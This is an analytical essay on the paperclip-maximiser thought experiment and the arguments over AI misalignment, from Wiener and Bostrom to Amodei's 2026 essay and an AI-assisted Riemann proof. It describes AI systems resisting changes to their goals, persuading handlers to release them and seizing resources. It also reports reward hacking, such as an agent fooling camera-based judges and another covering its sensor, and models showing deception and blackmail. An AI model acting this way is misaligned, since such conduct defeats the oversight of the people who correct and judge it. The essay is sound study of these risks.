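# The Paperclip Maximiser: Would an AI Catastrophe Be an Accident or a Hostile Act?

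## The paperclip maximiser and its predecessors

The paperclip maximiser is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Far more capable than any human, it turns the Earth, and then a growing part of space, into facilities for making paperclips. It has nothing against people, but they live on a planet whose matter it can use, and they might try to stop it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the story in 2003, a few months after Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had mentioned paperclips on a mailing list. It has since become the standard illustration of how an AI system could destroy humanity without malice. According to LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer*, an old wiki entry from the online forum that hosted much of the debate, the object is deliberately dull. Nobody is likely to build such a machine, and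 paperclips carry little emotional charge, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war.

The worry behind the paperclip story is older than the story itself. The mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote about machines with the wrong purpose in 1960, and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky discussed the same worry in the 1980s.

### Terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. A goal-directed system is an agent whose behaviour an observer can predict well by assuming that it chooses actions for their effect on some outcome. Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go better than any human, in *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works. The best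 players can predict that AlphaGo will win but not exactly where it will move, because if they could predict its moves, they would play as well as it does. Saying that a machine "wants" or "prefers" something is shorthand for predictions of this sort and implies nothing about feelings.

A final goal is one a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because that helps with something else. Catching the train is an instrumental goal for most commuters. Optimisation is the search for the option that scores highest on some measure. Yudkowsky reduces the paperclip machine to two factual questions, which are how many paperclips a given policy would produce and which policy would produce a very large number of them. A system need only keep answering these questions and carry out the winning policy to be a paperclip maximiser.

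Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment, has a more exact definition. The machine has a utility function, which is a rule that gives every possible future a score. If a future contains *n* paperclips and the *i*-th of them lasts *tᵢ* seconds, its score is

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

and the machine takes the action with the highest expected U. It need not calculate perfectly. All the definition requires is that, of any two actions whose consequences it has evaluated, it always prefers the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips. Human lives do not appear in the formula, so they count only through their effect on paperclips.

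Bostrom, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the most gifted humans at almost everything, from original science to sound judgement and dealing with other people. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue fails the test because it is good only at chess. Corporations and the scientific community fail it too, because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect. (Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, as Bostrom points out.)

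The paperclip stories are about misalignment, a mismatch between what a system pursues and what its developers intended it to pursue. They are not about misuse, which is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, as when a poisoner gets a recipe from one, because the people in the stories mean well, or at least mean no harm.

### Machines that take a purpose literally

Wiener, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. He cited the checkers programs of the day, which learned from the record of earlier games and after 10 to 20 hours of play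 could beat the person who had programmed them.

Wiener's examples of what might go wrong range from a bottle factory to nuclear war. In the first, the factory runs on a program that calls for maximum productivity, and the owner is bankrupted by a mountain of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. In the second, a learning machine controls the button in a nuclear war. It has to learn from war games, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even though the country is destroyed. Wiener saw the same pattern in folklore. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as consolation money from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son.

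A machine that follows instructions literally would be little more than a nuisance if people could always correct it in time. Wiener thought they often could not, because machines work faster than people can understand what the machines are doing. The sorcerer's apprentice might drown before he finds the spell that stops the broom. Wiener advised that anyone who starts a process too fast and irrevocable to interrupt should be sure that the machine's purpose is the one they really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

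The owner of the bottle factory loses control because information arrives too late, not because the factory resists. Wiener compares this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles fall over because they get no signals about where their limbs are. He comes closer to describing a contest of wills in a passage on slavery. Masters wanted slaves who were both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener held that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He thought a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman owner, and he expected more capable machines to bring the same trouble.

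Minsky (1984), in the "Society of Mind" version of his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, applied the stories of the apprentice and the monkey's paw to a new kind of software. He expected programmers to state their intentions instead of writing out procedures, and to let programs that understood those intentions choose the means. He warned that giving programs more choice would expose people to more accidents in which they discover too late that a program misinterpreted their goals, "perhaps even maliciously". He also doubted that people have clear wishes to express, since someone granted three wishes by a genie might well use the first to find out what to wish for.

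Minsky thought the gravest risk came from goal-achieving programs that use learning to make themselves ever more powerful. He warned that "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough for such programs to place their goals ahead of ours. He took varied examples from science fiction. The robots in Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* protect people from themselves, Arthur C. Clarke's HAL decides that humans cannot properly appreciate the mission they have given it, and Vinge's villain, the Mailman, has ambitions of its own. On Minsky's account, then, a careless design error can produce something that behaves like a rival.

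The story for which people usually cite Minsky is less well sourced. Somebody asks an AI system to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that stayed open until an AI-assisted proof in November 2026. The system finds the available computers inadequate and takes over the Earth's resources to build better ones. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI reports in a single sentence that Minsky once suggested this. The Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* credits him only with "possibly" originating the idea. In its version, the machine converts all the matter in the solar system into computronium (matter arranged to compute) and exterminates humanity in the process.

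The Riemann story, whoever first told it, goes beyond Wiener's factory, where the harm comes from the product itself as bottles pile up. A proof takes up hardly any room and nobody could object to having one, so all the damage comes from the resources the machine seizes to produce it.

### What the paperclips were for

Bostrom's 2003 paper is a few pages long, and he calls it a "cartoonish sketch". He mentions paperclips in two places, for different purposes.

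Paperclips first appear in Bostrom's list of ways in which superintelligence would differ from other technologies, under the point that artificial intellects need not have humanlike motives. His first example is reassuring. Humans are rarely willing slaves, but a superintelligence could have serving humanity as its highest goal and no desire to revolt. It could also have an arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist "with all its might" any attempt to change it. The example does not yet include a factory, a programmer's error or a dead planet. Bostrom is making a claim about what kinds of mind are possible, which he later named the orthogonality thesis.

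Before returning to the paperclips, Bostrom argues for two further claims. One is that a superintelligence would keep its goal. A system whose top goal is X judges every option by how well it serves X. Changing its top goal to Y would usually mean less X, so it has reason to stay as it is. Bostrom limits this argument to systems with a definite top goal, which humans may not have. He draws from it the hopeful lesson that a machine that starts out friendly will not deliberately rid itself of its friendliness. The other claim is that the first superintelligence might have no rivals. It could kill other agents, persuade them or block their interference, and even on an isolated computer it might talk its handlers into letting it out.

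The second use comes in a discussion of how people might fail to give a superintelligence philanthropic goals. Its creators might deliberately build it to serve only a select group, or "a well-meaning team of programmers" might make "a big mistake in designing its goal system". Such a mistake could produce a superintelligence whose goal is to make paperclips, and which converts the whole Earth, then increasing amounts of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom also describes a less obvious failure, a false utopia that looks desirable to us now but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing. In 2003 he still concluded that the best way to minimise overall risk was to build superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could help against other dangers such as nanotechnology in war.

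Yudkowsky tells the story differently. He told Harris that somebody had argued that humans should not constrain things smarter than themselves, because whatever those things create will be worthwhile. He replied that he feared a superintelligence with a "randomly rolled" utility function whose maximum happens to be a tiny molecular shape that looks like a paperclip. In this version, nobody wants or asks for paperclips. The developers want something sensible, but they fail at the technically difficult job of getting a machine to have a particular goal, keep it and carry it out in the real world, so the machine ends up valuing something else. "Paperclips" stands for anything that would still be worthless after the most generous allowance for forms of value that humans do not yet understand.

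He regards the popular version, in which the AI running a paperclip factory takes over the universe, as a distortion. He argued that the first general AI will come from a laboratory trying to build one, and that the people there will not be foolish enough to tell it to make paperclips. A commenter on GreaterWrong, a LessWrong mirror, quotes his summary of the misreading, which is also a fair description of Wiener's bottle factory: AIs mechanically carry out orders, so the machine does what the humans had in mind, "but too much of it".

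Editors of the LessWrong entry later renamed the paperclip maximiser the "squiggle maximiser" to make Yudkowsky's meaning clearer. In a historical note, they distinguish an outer alignment failure, in which people give the machine the wrong goal, from an inner one, in which people give it one goal but its internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to humans. An early version of the entry stated flatly that inner failure was the originally intended lesson, but a later edit said only that Yudkowsky "has since stated" this. Readers objected that paperclips and squiggles are different ideas, and one had never seen an argument for why molecular squiggles should be a more likely outcome than anything else.

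The written record gives the sceptics some support. In his message of 11 March 2003, Yudkowsky wrote of "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". The message doesn't mention tiny shapes or explain how the AI got that goal. He may have written a fuller message that nobody has found, but for now the squiggle reading rests on what he said years later. It is also unclear who had the idea first. Bostrom presented his paper that summer, according to a discussion on GreaterWrong, and must have written it some time before. Yudkowsky told Harris that the idea was his as far as he knew, but that it could be Bostrom's.

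Bostrom's wording fits either version. A big mistake in designing a goal system might be a badly chosen instruction, or a way of building the system that failed to give it the goal its designers chose.

### The argument the stories share

On Econlib (2016), the economist Bryan Caplan worked through a numbered list of the claims behind the fear of AI. He agreed with part of the first item, that AIs are not "automatically nice", and found the rest too full of jargon to judge. In plainer words the argument runs roughly like this:

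1. Some advanced AI system pursues a final goal with few limits on how far it goes or what means it uses.
2. That goal is not the one people want it to have.
3. Most goals of this kind favour gaining resources and resisting interference.
4. The system is able to prevail over the people who try to stop it.
5. Therefore the system takes what people need in order to live, or takes control of their future for good.

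The difference between paperclips and squiggles affects only how the second premise comes to be true. The argument requires a mismatch, whatever its source. The third premise, which the literature calls instrumental convergence, matters more than it may seem to. Wiener's war machine needs no drive to gain power, because its owners have already given it weapons. His bottle factory never gains any power, so the damage stops at bankruptcy. A machine with a harmless job, like proving a theorem or making stationery, threatens everyone only if something leads it to acquire power that nobody gave it, and the third premise is meant to explain why it would. But that premise is about most goals, and engineers do not pick goals at random, so the conclusion depends on whether the premise holds for the goals that real development produces.

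Minsky, Bostrom and Yudkowsky also describe the disaster in different moral terms. Minsky wrote of an accident and Bostrom of a mistake by well-meaning people. Yudkowsky's 2003 message was about "hostile AIs", yet his best-known line on the subject, which heads the old LessWrong entry, is that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", and merely has another use for your atoms. That line denies ill will but not intent. Unlike a bursting dam, the paperclip maximiser can foresee what its plan will do to people, expects them to object, and prepares for their resistance because resistance would mean fewer paperclips. Nobody wanted the outcome, yet the machine brings it about on purpose, so it is unclear whether to call it an accident, a hostile act, or both.

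## What it means to pursue a goal without limit

The argument starts from a system that pursues a final goal with few limits on how far it goes or what means it uses. Most things people build or hire to do a job have a goal in some sense, but hardly any behave like that. A taxi driver taking a passenger to the station does not demolish houses to shorten the route. The premise therefore requires more than a goal, and discussions of the paperclip maximiser tend to conflate four properties: having a goal, maximising expected utility, having only one goal, and having a goal with no upper bound.

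### Goals, maximisers and bounds

A taxi driver and a guided missile both have goals in the minimal sense that an observer can predict their behaviour by assuming they steer towards a destination. Having a goal in this sense does not tell us how hard they will pursue it or what they would sacrifice to reach it.

Maximising expected utility is much more demanding. An agent with a utility function rarely knows which outcome an action will have, so it weights each outcome's score by its probability. For an action *a* with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, the expected utility is

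EU(a) = P(o₁ | a) × U(o₁) + P(o₂ | a) × U(o₂) + … + P(oₙ | a) × U(oₙ)

where P(oᵢ | a) is the probability of outcome oᵢ if the agent does *a*, and U(oᵢ) is the score of that outcome. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest EU. Suppose a machine scores one point per paperclip. It can make 1,000 paperclips for certain, or try a new process that has a one-in-ten chance of making 20,000 and otherwise makes none. The expected scores are 1,000 and 2,000, so the machine tries the new process, although it will probably end up with nothing. If the new process would also flood a village, its expected score is still 2,000.

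Maximising has little to do with how many goals a machine has or whether its goal has an upper bound. The number of goals depends on how many things U counts, and a goal has an upper bound if there is a score that no outcome could beat. AlphaGo has a single goal with an upper bound, since a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and a bigger win earns nothing extra. The consumers in economics textbooks maximise expected utility over food, housing, holidays and other goods, and nobody considers them dangerous. A stamp collector may have a single goal with no upper bound and still stop for dinner, because he is not maximising anything.

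The machine in the paperclip stories is a maximiser in the strong sense that it always prefers to achieve more of its goal, or to be more certain of achieving it, however much this harms everything else. The preference for certainty is easy to overlook, but because of it the most obvious fix, capping the number of paperclips, would not work.

### A million paperclips and no more

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that asking for a finite number of paperclips does not remove the problem. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (Salib and Goldstein, 2025) retells his example. A very powerful AI has the goal of making exactly one million paperclips. It makes them, but it can never be completely certain that it counted correctly. Without any malfunction, it keeps checking and eventually converts the solar system into infrastructure for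 counting paperclips more accurately.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Let the machine score 1 if exactly a million paperclips exist and 0 if not, so that its expected utility is simply the probability that it has succeeded. After the first count, it puts the chance of a mistake at 0.001. Each further check catches and corrects half of the mistakes that might remain. (The correcting matters, because a machine that only learned more about the pile would not make success any likelier.) After *n* checks,

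EU = 1 − 0.001 / 2ⁿ

The score rises with every check but never reaches 1, so a machine with no other use for its time keeps checking forever. All the checks it could ever make would add no more than 0.001 to the score. An ordinary computer would round the score up to exactly 1 after about 45 checks, but rounding error is not a reliable safeguard.

Now suppose the designers subtract 0.0001 from the score for every check.

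| Check | Doubt before | Doubt after | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | +0.0004 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 | +0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.00025 | 0.000125 | 0.000125 | +0.000025 |
| 4 | 0.000125 | 0.0000625 | 0.0000625 | −0.0000375 |

The penalty for a fourth check is larger than the gain, so the machine stops after three, with a one-in-8,000 chance that it has miscounted. Even if the penalty were only a billionth of a point per check, the machine would stop after 19.

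Penalising each check is an easy solution if the machine can only make checks of a fixed size. Otherwise, the machine has a reason to make each check as thorough as it can, because the penalty depends on the number of checks and not on the damage they do. Three modest checks earn it 0.000575 after penalties, whereas one gigantic check that removed practically all the doubt would earn about 0.0009. The machine would choose the gigantic check even if it meant covering a continent with sensors. To prevent this, the designers would have to penalise its use of land and energy, the disruption it causes, and harm to whatever else they want it to spare. It could still use or damage anything they left out without penalty.

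Instead of a maximiser, designers could build a system that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9 per cent chance of success. For that system, the first count would be enough. It would have no reason to prefer the continent of sensors, but no reason to reject it either, because that plan also meets the threshold. The system's safety would depend on which acceptable plan it happened to find first.

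Limiting the goal therefore does little by itself to limit what a maximiser will do. Whether the premise is plausible depends mainly on whether advanced AI systems will be maximisers.

### The coherence argument

The best-known reason to expect machines to be maximisers, even though people are not, is the coherence argument. The philosophers Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro. According to the argument, others can manipulate a system to its disadvantage unless it behaves like an expected-utility maximiser. Sufficiently advanced systems will not leave themselves open to this, so they will behave like maximisers.

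The standard illustration is a system with circular preferences. It prefers a bicycle to a guitar, a guitar to a camera, and a camera to a bicycle, and it will pay £1 for any swap it likes. It starts with the bicycle. A dealer sells it the camera for the bicycle and £1, then the guitar for the camera and £1, then the bicycle for the guitar and £1. The system has the bicycle again but is £3 poorer, and the dealer can repeat the trades. A system that scores the three objects with a utility function cannot be exploited this way, because a bicycle cannot score both higher and lower than a camera.

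Other irregular preferences lead to other traps. The argument draws much of its force from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. If an agent can rank any two options, never ranks options in a circle, and meets two further conditions on how it treats gambles, it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function.

Bales, in separate work, and Elliott Thornley have objected to the coherence argument. As Bales and colleagues summarise it, part of their case is that avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility are less closely connected than simple versions of the argument assume. An agent might, for instance, have no preference between a bicycle and a guitar, and still have none if the bicycle has a bell, even though it prefers a bicycle with a bell to one without. A dealer could try to exploit this by offering the agent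 the guitar for its bicycle with a bell, and then a bicycle without a bell for the guitar. The agent can protect itself by never accepting anything worse than what it has already given up. Yet no utility function describes its preferences. The guitar would have to score the same as each bicycle, so the two bicycles would score the same, but the agent prefers the one with a bell.

A worse problem for the argument from coherence to paperclips is that the theorem doesn't restrict what the utility function is about. For any behaviour, we can write a function that gives 1 to that behaviour and 0 to everything else, so even a stone lying in a field counts as maximising a utility function. A system that answers one question and then stops can also be coherent. The paperclip machine is dangerous because its score depends on the state of the whole world for as long as the world lasts, and a system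 doesn't need such a score to avoid every set of trades a dealer could use to exploit it.

The argument also requires someone to offer the trades that exploit an agent's circular preferences. Developers have good reason to remove weaknesses that cost them money, but circular preferences that nobody finds cost them nothing, so training may never remove them.

Bales and colleagues report a more practical argument for expecting AI systems to have goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that systems which have goals and plan for them are well placed to carry out complex tasks. Developers might therefore build in the necessary structure on purpose, as the makers of Auto-GPT did when they gave a version of ChatGPT access to the internet and other tools. Goal pursuit might also emerge unintentionally when developers train a system on complicated tasks. But Eric Drexler, a researcher best known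 for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind.

Carlsmith's case is persuasive but limited. Customers will pay for a system that can work on a project for a week without supervision, and such a system is clearly goal-directed. But a good employee can also work on a project for a week, and she is useful without being willing to take over the company to make sure she finishes.

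### The dispute over monomania

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of AI. He rejects the view that AI systems will simply do what their developers trained them to do, because companies have already seen obsessions, deception, blackmail and cheating in their models. He also rejects the view that training will inevitably produce systems that seize power. He thinks its supporters have mistaken a vague conceptual argument for a proof, and that one of their hidden assumptions is that AI models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal", which they pursue in a clean, consequentialist way, choosing actions purely for their outcomes.

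Amodei's evidence comes from how companies make language models. In pre-training, a model learns from an enormous volume of human writing and, he says, inherits a vast range of humanlike motivations, or "personas". Developers then shape its behaviour in post-training, which in his account mostly selects among these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. Post-training can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so that it need not work out every method from its goal.

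Yudkowsky replies that the argument never depended on the machine having only one goal. Writers on the subject gave their imaginary superintelligence a single goal because that makes the mechanics easier to explain, and a machine with a hundred goals would do just as much damage. He imagines a machine that scores 2 points for a paperclip, 3 for a staple and 1,000 for a giant mechanical clock. Suppose a paperclip weighs a gram, a staple 0.03 grams and a clock a tonne. A gram of metal then earns 2 points as a paperclip, 100 as staples and a thousandth of a point as part of a clock. The machine therefore turns everything into staples, just as it would if staples were its only goal. If extra staples lose value as the pile grows, some metal will go to other things, but none will go to people.

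That is a good reply to anyone who finds safety in numbers. Yudkowsky goes further, though, and says that the number of goals has no bearing on anything, which depends on the shape of the utility function and on what the goals are. Suppose each doubling of the resources devoted to a goal adds the same amount to the score:

U = w₁ log x₁ + w₂ log x₂ + … + wₙ log xₙ

Here xᵢ is the share of resources given to goal *i* and wᵢ is that goal's weight. A maximiser with this function divides its resources in proportion to the weights. If human welfare had one per cent of the total weight, people would get one per cent of everything, and one per cent of the solar system is far more than humanity has ever had. So it matters a great deal whether one of the hundred goals is about us. Motives learned from human writing would probably include some concern for people, although they might also include some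 less attractive things.

The two sides disagree more deeply about the other half of Amodei's sentence, which concerns whether models pursue their goals in a consequentialist way. In the online argument that followed, one of his defenders compared two programming agents. The first searches for actions that would maximise the probability that the software gets written, and finds that taking over the world is one of them. The second has learned from training to do the sorts of things that produce good code. It might understand the argument for taking over the world and, like most people, not be moved to act on it.

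Amodei's critics replied that this describes current models and reveals little about powerful ones. They argued that choosing actions for their outcomes is so effective that systems that do it will beat systems that don't. Even if one company builds a capable AI without this tendency, somebody else can build a stronger one that has it. The defender objected that this is an argument about reckless humans. That objection is right but less reassuring than it sounds, because the paperclip argument requires only *some* advanced system to be a maximiser. But the critics have given up the idea that every capable system must become one.

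Amodei still defends what he calls a more moderate and more robust version of the worry. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent, focused and persistent, increasingly so as models learn to complete longer tasks, an ability researchers have begun to measure. Some of those persistent behaviours will be destructive. A model might decide that humanity deserves extermination because people eat animals, or conclude that it is playing a video game whose aim is to defeat all the other players. Neither model starts out as a maximiser, but a very capable model that believed it was in a video game could be hard to distinguish from one.

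Salib and Goldstein made a similar diagnosis eight months before Amodei. They could not imagine a model like Claude neurotically counting and recounting the paperclips it had fetched for a user. They read the classic argument as predicting that systems will behave more like maximisers as their reasoning improves, but language models had become excellent reasoners without showing any sign of such behaviour. They thought this was because the models had learned to reason largely by imitating humans.

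But they also saw why this might not last. Developers now train reasoning models further by rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers to questions a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, which found strategies that no human had taught it. Salib and Goldstein suggested that such training could push models back towards the alien behaviour that earlier writers expected. If so, Amodei's reassurance should weaken as more of a model's training rewards results, because the humanlike personas he described come from imitation.

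### A machine that settled the Riemann hypothesis

Computers can check answers more reliably in mathematics than in any other field. In November 2026, mathematics provided a real counterpart to Minsky's story about an AI that takes over the Earth to settle the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The volunteers who work on Lean and Mathlib, its main mathematics library, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

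Alpöge says he chose the direction of the collaboration. He had two ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. From there Claude "far outpaced" him. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström attributes the result to "judicious and patient prompting" of an unreleased model. The work took about six weeks. According to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge's timeline begins on 6 October, with a result OpenAI had announced, and ends on 16 November.

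Proving a theorem is a bounded goal. Once a correct proof exists, further work can only add certainty, so the mathematicians were in the same position as the machine that has made its million paperclips. Dozens of people still compiled the code for themselves, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement. Several proof checkers also verified the argument, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. After about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence and stopped. Checking takes time, and people have other things to do. Because people organised these checks, their decision to stop is not evidence of when Claude would have stopped.

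The episode refutes the reading of Minsky's story in which the disaster follows from the difficulty of the task or from the ability to do it. A machine can be clever enough to settle the Riemann hypothesis without turning the planet into computers.

This case is much weaker evidence about maximisers. Minsky's machine takes over the Earth because it finds the available computers inadequate. Alpöge and Claude found a proof with the computers they had, so they never faced that shortage. A machine whose only goal was the proof might have spent those six weeks the same way, because doing mathematics was the quickest way to get one. Alpöge was also there to choose the direction, and the task had a natural end. A harder test would set a system a problem it could not solve with the computers it had, leave it alone for a long time, and give it a way to obtain more without permission.

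A system whose goal is to get a checker to accept its proof can either write a correct proof or exploit a bug in the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that some people began to worry about such exploits in 2026, as AI models got better at finding bugs and wrote ever longer proofs. Breitner, who created one of the formally verified checkers, has never seen an AI agent try this unless somebody had asked it to. As a precaution, the Lean and Mathlib communities still ran their checks on an inert export of the proof, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files.

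Yudkowsky took the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning about what AI systems will be able to do, which would hold even if Claude's goals were exactly the ones Anthropic intended. In comments that Mowshowitz quotes, he called the hypothesis the obvious canary in the coal mine for dangerously advanced AI. He compared the result to a private company announcing that it had enriched a million tons of uranium to 15 per cent, which is short of weapons grade, by a process that might be able to go further. A week earlier, forecasters had not expected a proof until 2035. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI.

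## Why a capable system might have the wrong goal

The paperclip argument also assumes that the system's goal is not the one people want it to have. According to the orthogonality thesis, a machine of any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where more or less every point is a possible agent. The thesis is the standard answer to the many people who expect a machine clever enough to take over a planet to see that paperclips are not worth the trouble.

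Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and deliberately leaves out wisdom and conscience. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about pain as other people do, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. This man would rather schedule agony for Tuesday than a mild ache for Wednesday. Parfit considered him irrational, but Bostrom points out that he could still be an excellent planner. Even if there are moral truths that every fully rational being would grasp and obey, a machine might lack the faculty for grasping them and still plan superbly.

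The thesis has minor exceptions. A very simple mind would not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### What the thesis leaves open

We can't infer from this which goals developers will produce. A pack of cards can be in any order, but new packs usually come sorted. Bostrom says in a footnote that his thesis concerns logical possibility, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might still be hard in practice.

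*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises people for moving from the weak claim that an unfriendly superintelligence could exist to the much stronger claim that one probably will. Some go further and treat intelligence and goals as unrelated, so that a superintelligence's goal is effectively random and almost certainly fatal to us. In a poll for the post, 14 of 16 people thought the orthogonality thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose the reading that is only about what is possible. The samples are tiny, and some of the 14 may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. But the thesis is a poor basis for a forecast if its meaning changes with the wording of a poll. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* adds to the confusion by using "weak" and "strong" for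 two claims that are both about possibility: that a paperclip-making agent could exist, and that it need not be twisted or inefficient.

Besides arguing that a capable AI could have a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, Bostrom says such an AI would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. That seemed reasonable in 2012. Since then, companies have built highly capable models that picked up many humanlike dispositions from human writing, and nobody has built a highly capable general reasoner whose only goal is as simple as counting sand. Bales and colleagues report that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had already argued that safety depends on the goals future systems actually develop, which human intentions and training methods will constrain.

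*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes only from the weak claim that even a highly intelligent system is not guaranteed to care about human welfare. This is still useful because it removes a reason for confidence, but it does not show that anything will go wrong.

Some critics dispute even this. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for Bostrom's narrow kind of intelligence, but argue that a machine could threaten humanity only if it could also reflect on its goals and revise them. They say such a machine would seek ethical coherence and might drop an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues answer that many people have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip scenario highly unrealistic on the grounds that evolved intelligence cannot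 be separated from values, because a creature's needs shape what it learns. But values shaped by a creature's own needs need not include concern for others.

### Three ways to end up with the wrong goal

The case that wrong goals are likely rests on how AI systems get their goals. Researchers describe three ways well-meaning people could end up with a system that pursues the wrong goal.

The most familiar reason is that the system takes an instruction literally. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. People ask a superintelligent system to find a cure for cancer as quickly as possible, since someone dies of it every 3.5 seconds. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person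 several kinds of tumour so that it can test the compounds on everybody, which is the fastest way to find a cure.

A system can also learn from a reward that measures the wrong thing, which researchers call reward misspecification. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different ways of doing a task, developers score the results, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more common. In one experiment that Thorstad describes, researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes. It learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Human judges do not necessarily solve the problem. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, mention an agent whose task was to grasp a ball while people assessed it through a camera. It learned to fool them by holding its arm between the camera and the ball.

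Even a correct reward can teach the wrong goal if two things always go together in training but not afterwards, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys where there were many chests and few keys. When they moved it to a place with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys for their own sake. Collecting every key had been a good way to open chests during training, so the reward had reinforced both habits. More varied training does not always help. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a maze in which agents had to find some cheese but learned to head for the upper right corner, where the cheese usually was. The agents still made this mistake when researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

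The route matters because different people make the mistake in each case. Whoever asked for a cure at any speed worded the request badly, although the developers also built a machine that took it literally. In the tomato example, whoever designed the reward made the mistake, and the users may have asked for exactly the right thing. In the keys example, the instruction and the reward were both correct, but the trainers used too narrow a range of environments, and somebody then put the agent in a different one. An investigator would not find the wrong goal in the code, because nobody wrote it down. In the terms LessWrong's editors use, the tomato example is an outer alignment failure and the keys example is an inner one.

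Popular retellings of the paperclip story nearly always use the literal instruction. A factory owner asks for as many paperclips as possible, and the audience sees the mistake at once. The plot is as old as the Midas myth, and people can tell it without explaining how machines are trained. But it also suggests that more careful wording would solve the problem, which would not have helped with the bucket or the keys.

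### Knowing what people want

The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the stories are self-refuting. In 2018, in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots*, he wrote that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but "so moronic" that they put it in charge of everything before testing it. They also require an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains that still causes havoc through elementary misunderstandings. Pinker argues that working out what a speaker means is part of intelligence, and that a robot would respond to "Kill the light" by pulling out a pistol only in a television comedy.

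This is a good objection to the literal instruction, since Russell's cancer machine has read all of medicine and presumably knows that patients would like to survive the trial. But a system can know what people want without having that as its goal. A good tax adviser may understand a law's purpose better than the politicians who passed it, and use that understanding to find a way round it. The agent with the bucket was far too simple to understand its trainers, but even perfect understanding would have given it no reason to water the tomatoes unless its goals included doing what the trainers wanted.

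Pinker himself supplies the premise for this reply when he says in the same essay that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". In a later debate with Russell, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020), he called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" name for the philosopher David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence. He uses the distinction to show that a clever machine need not want to dominate us, but it equally shows that such a machine need not want to do what we meant.

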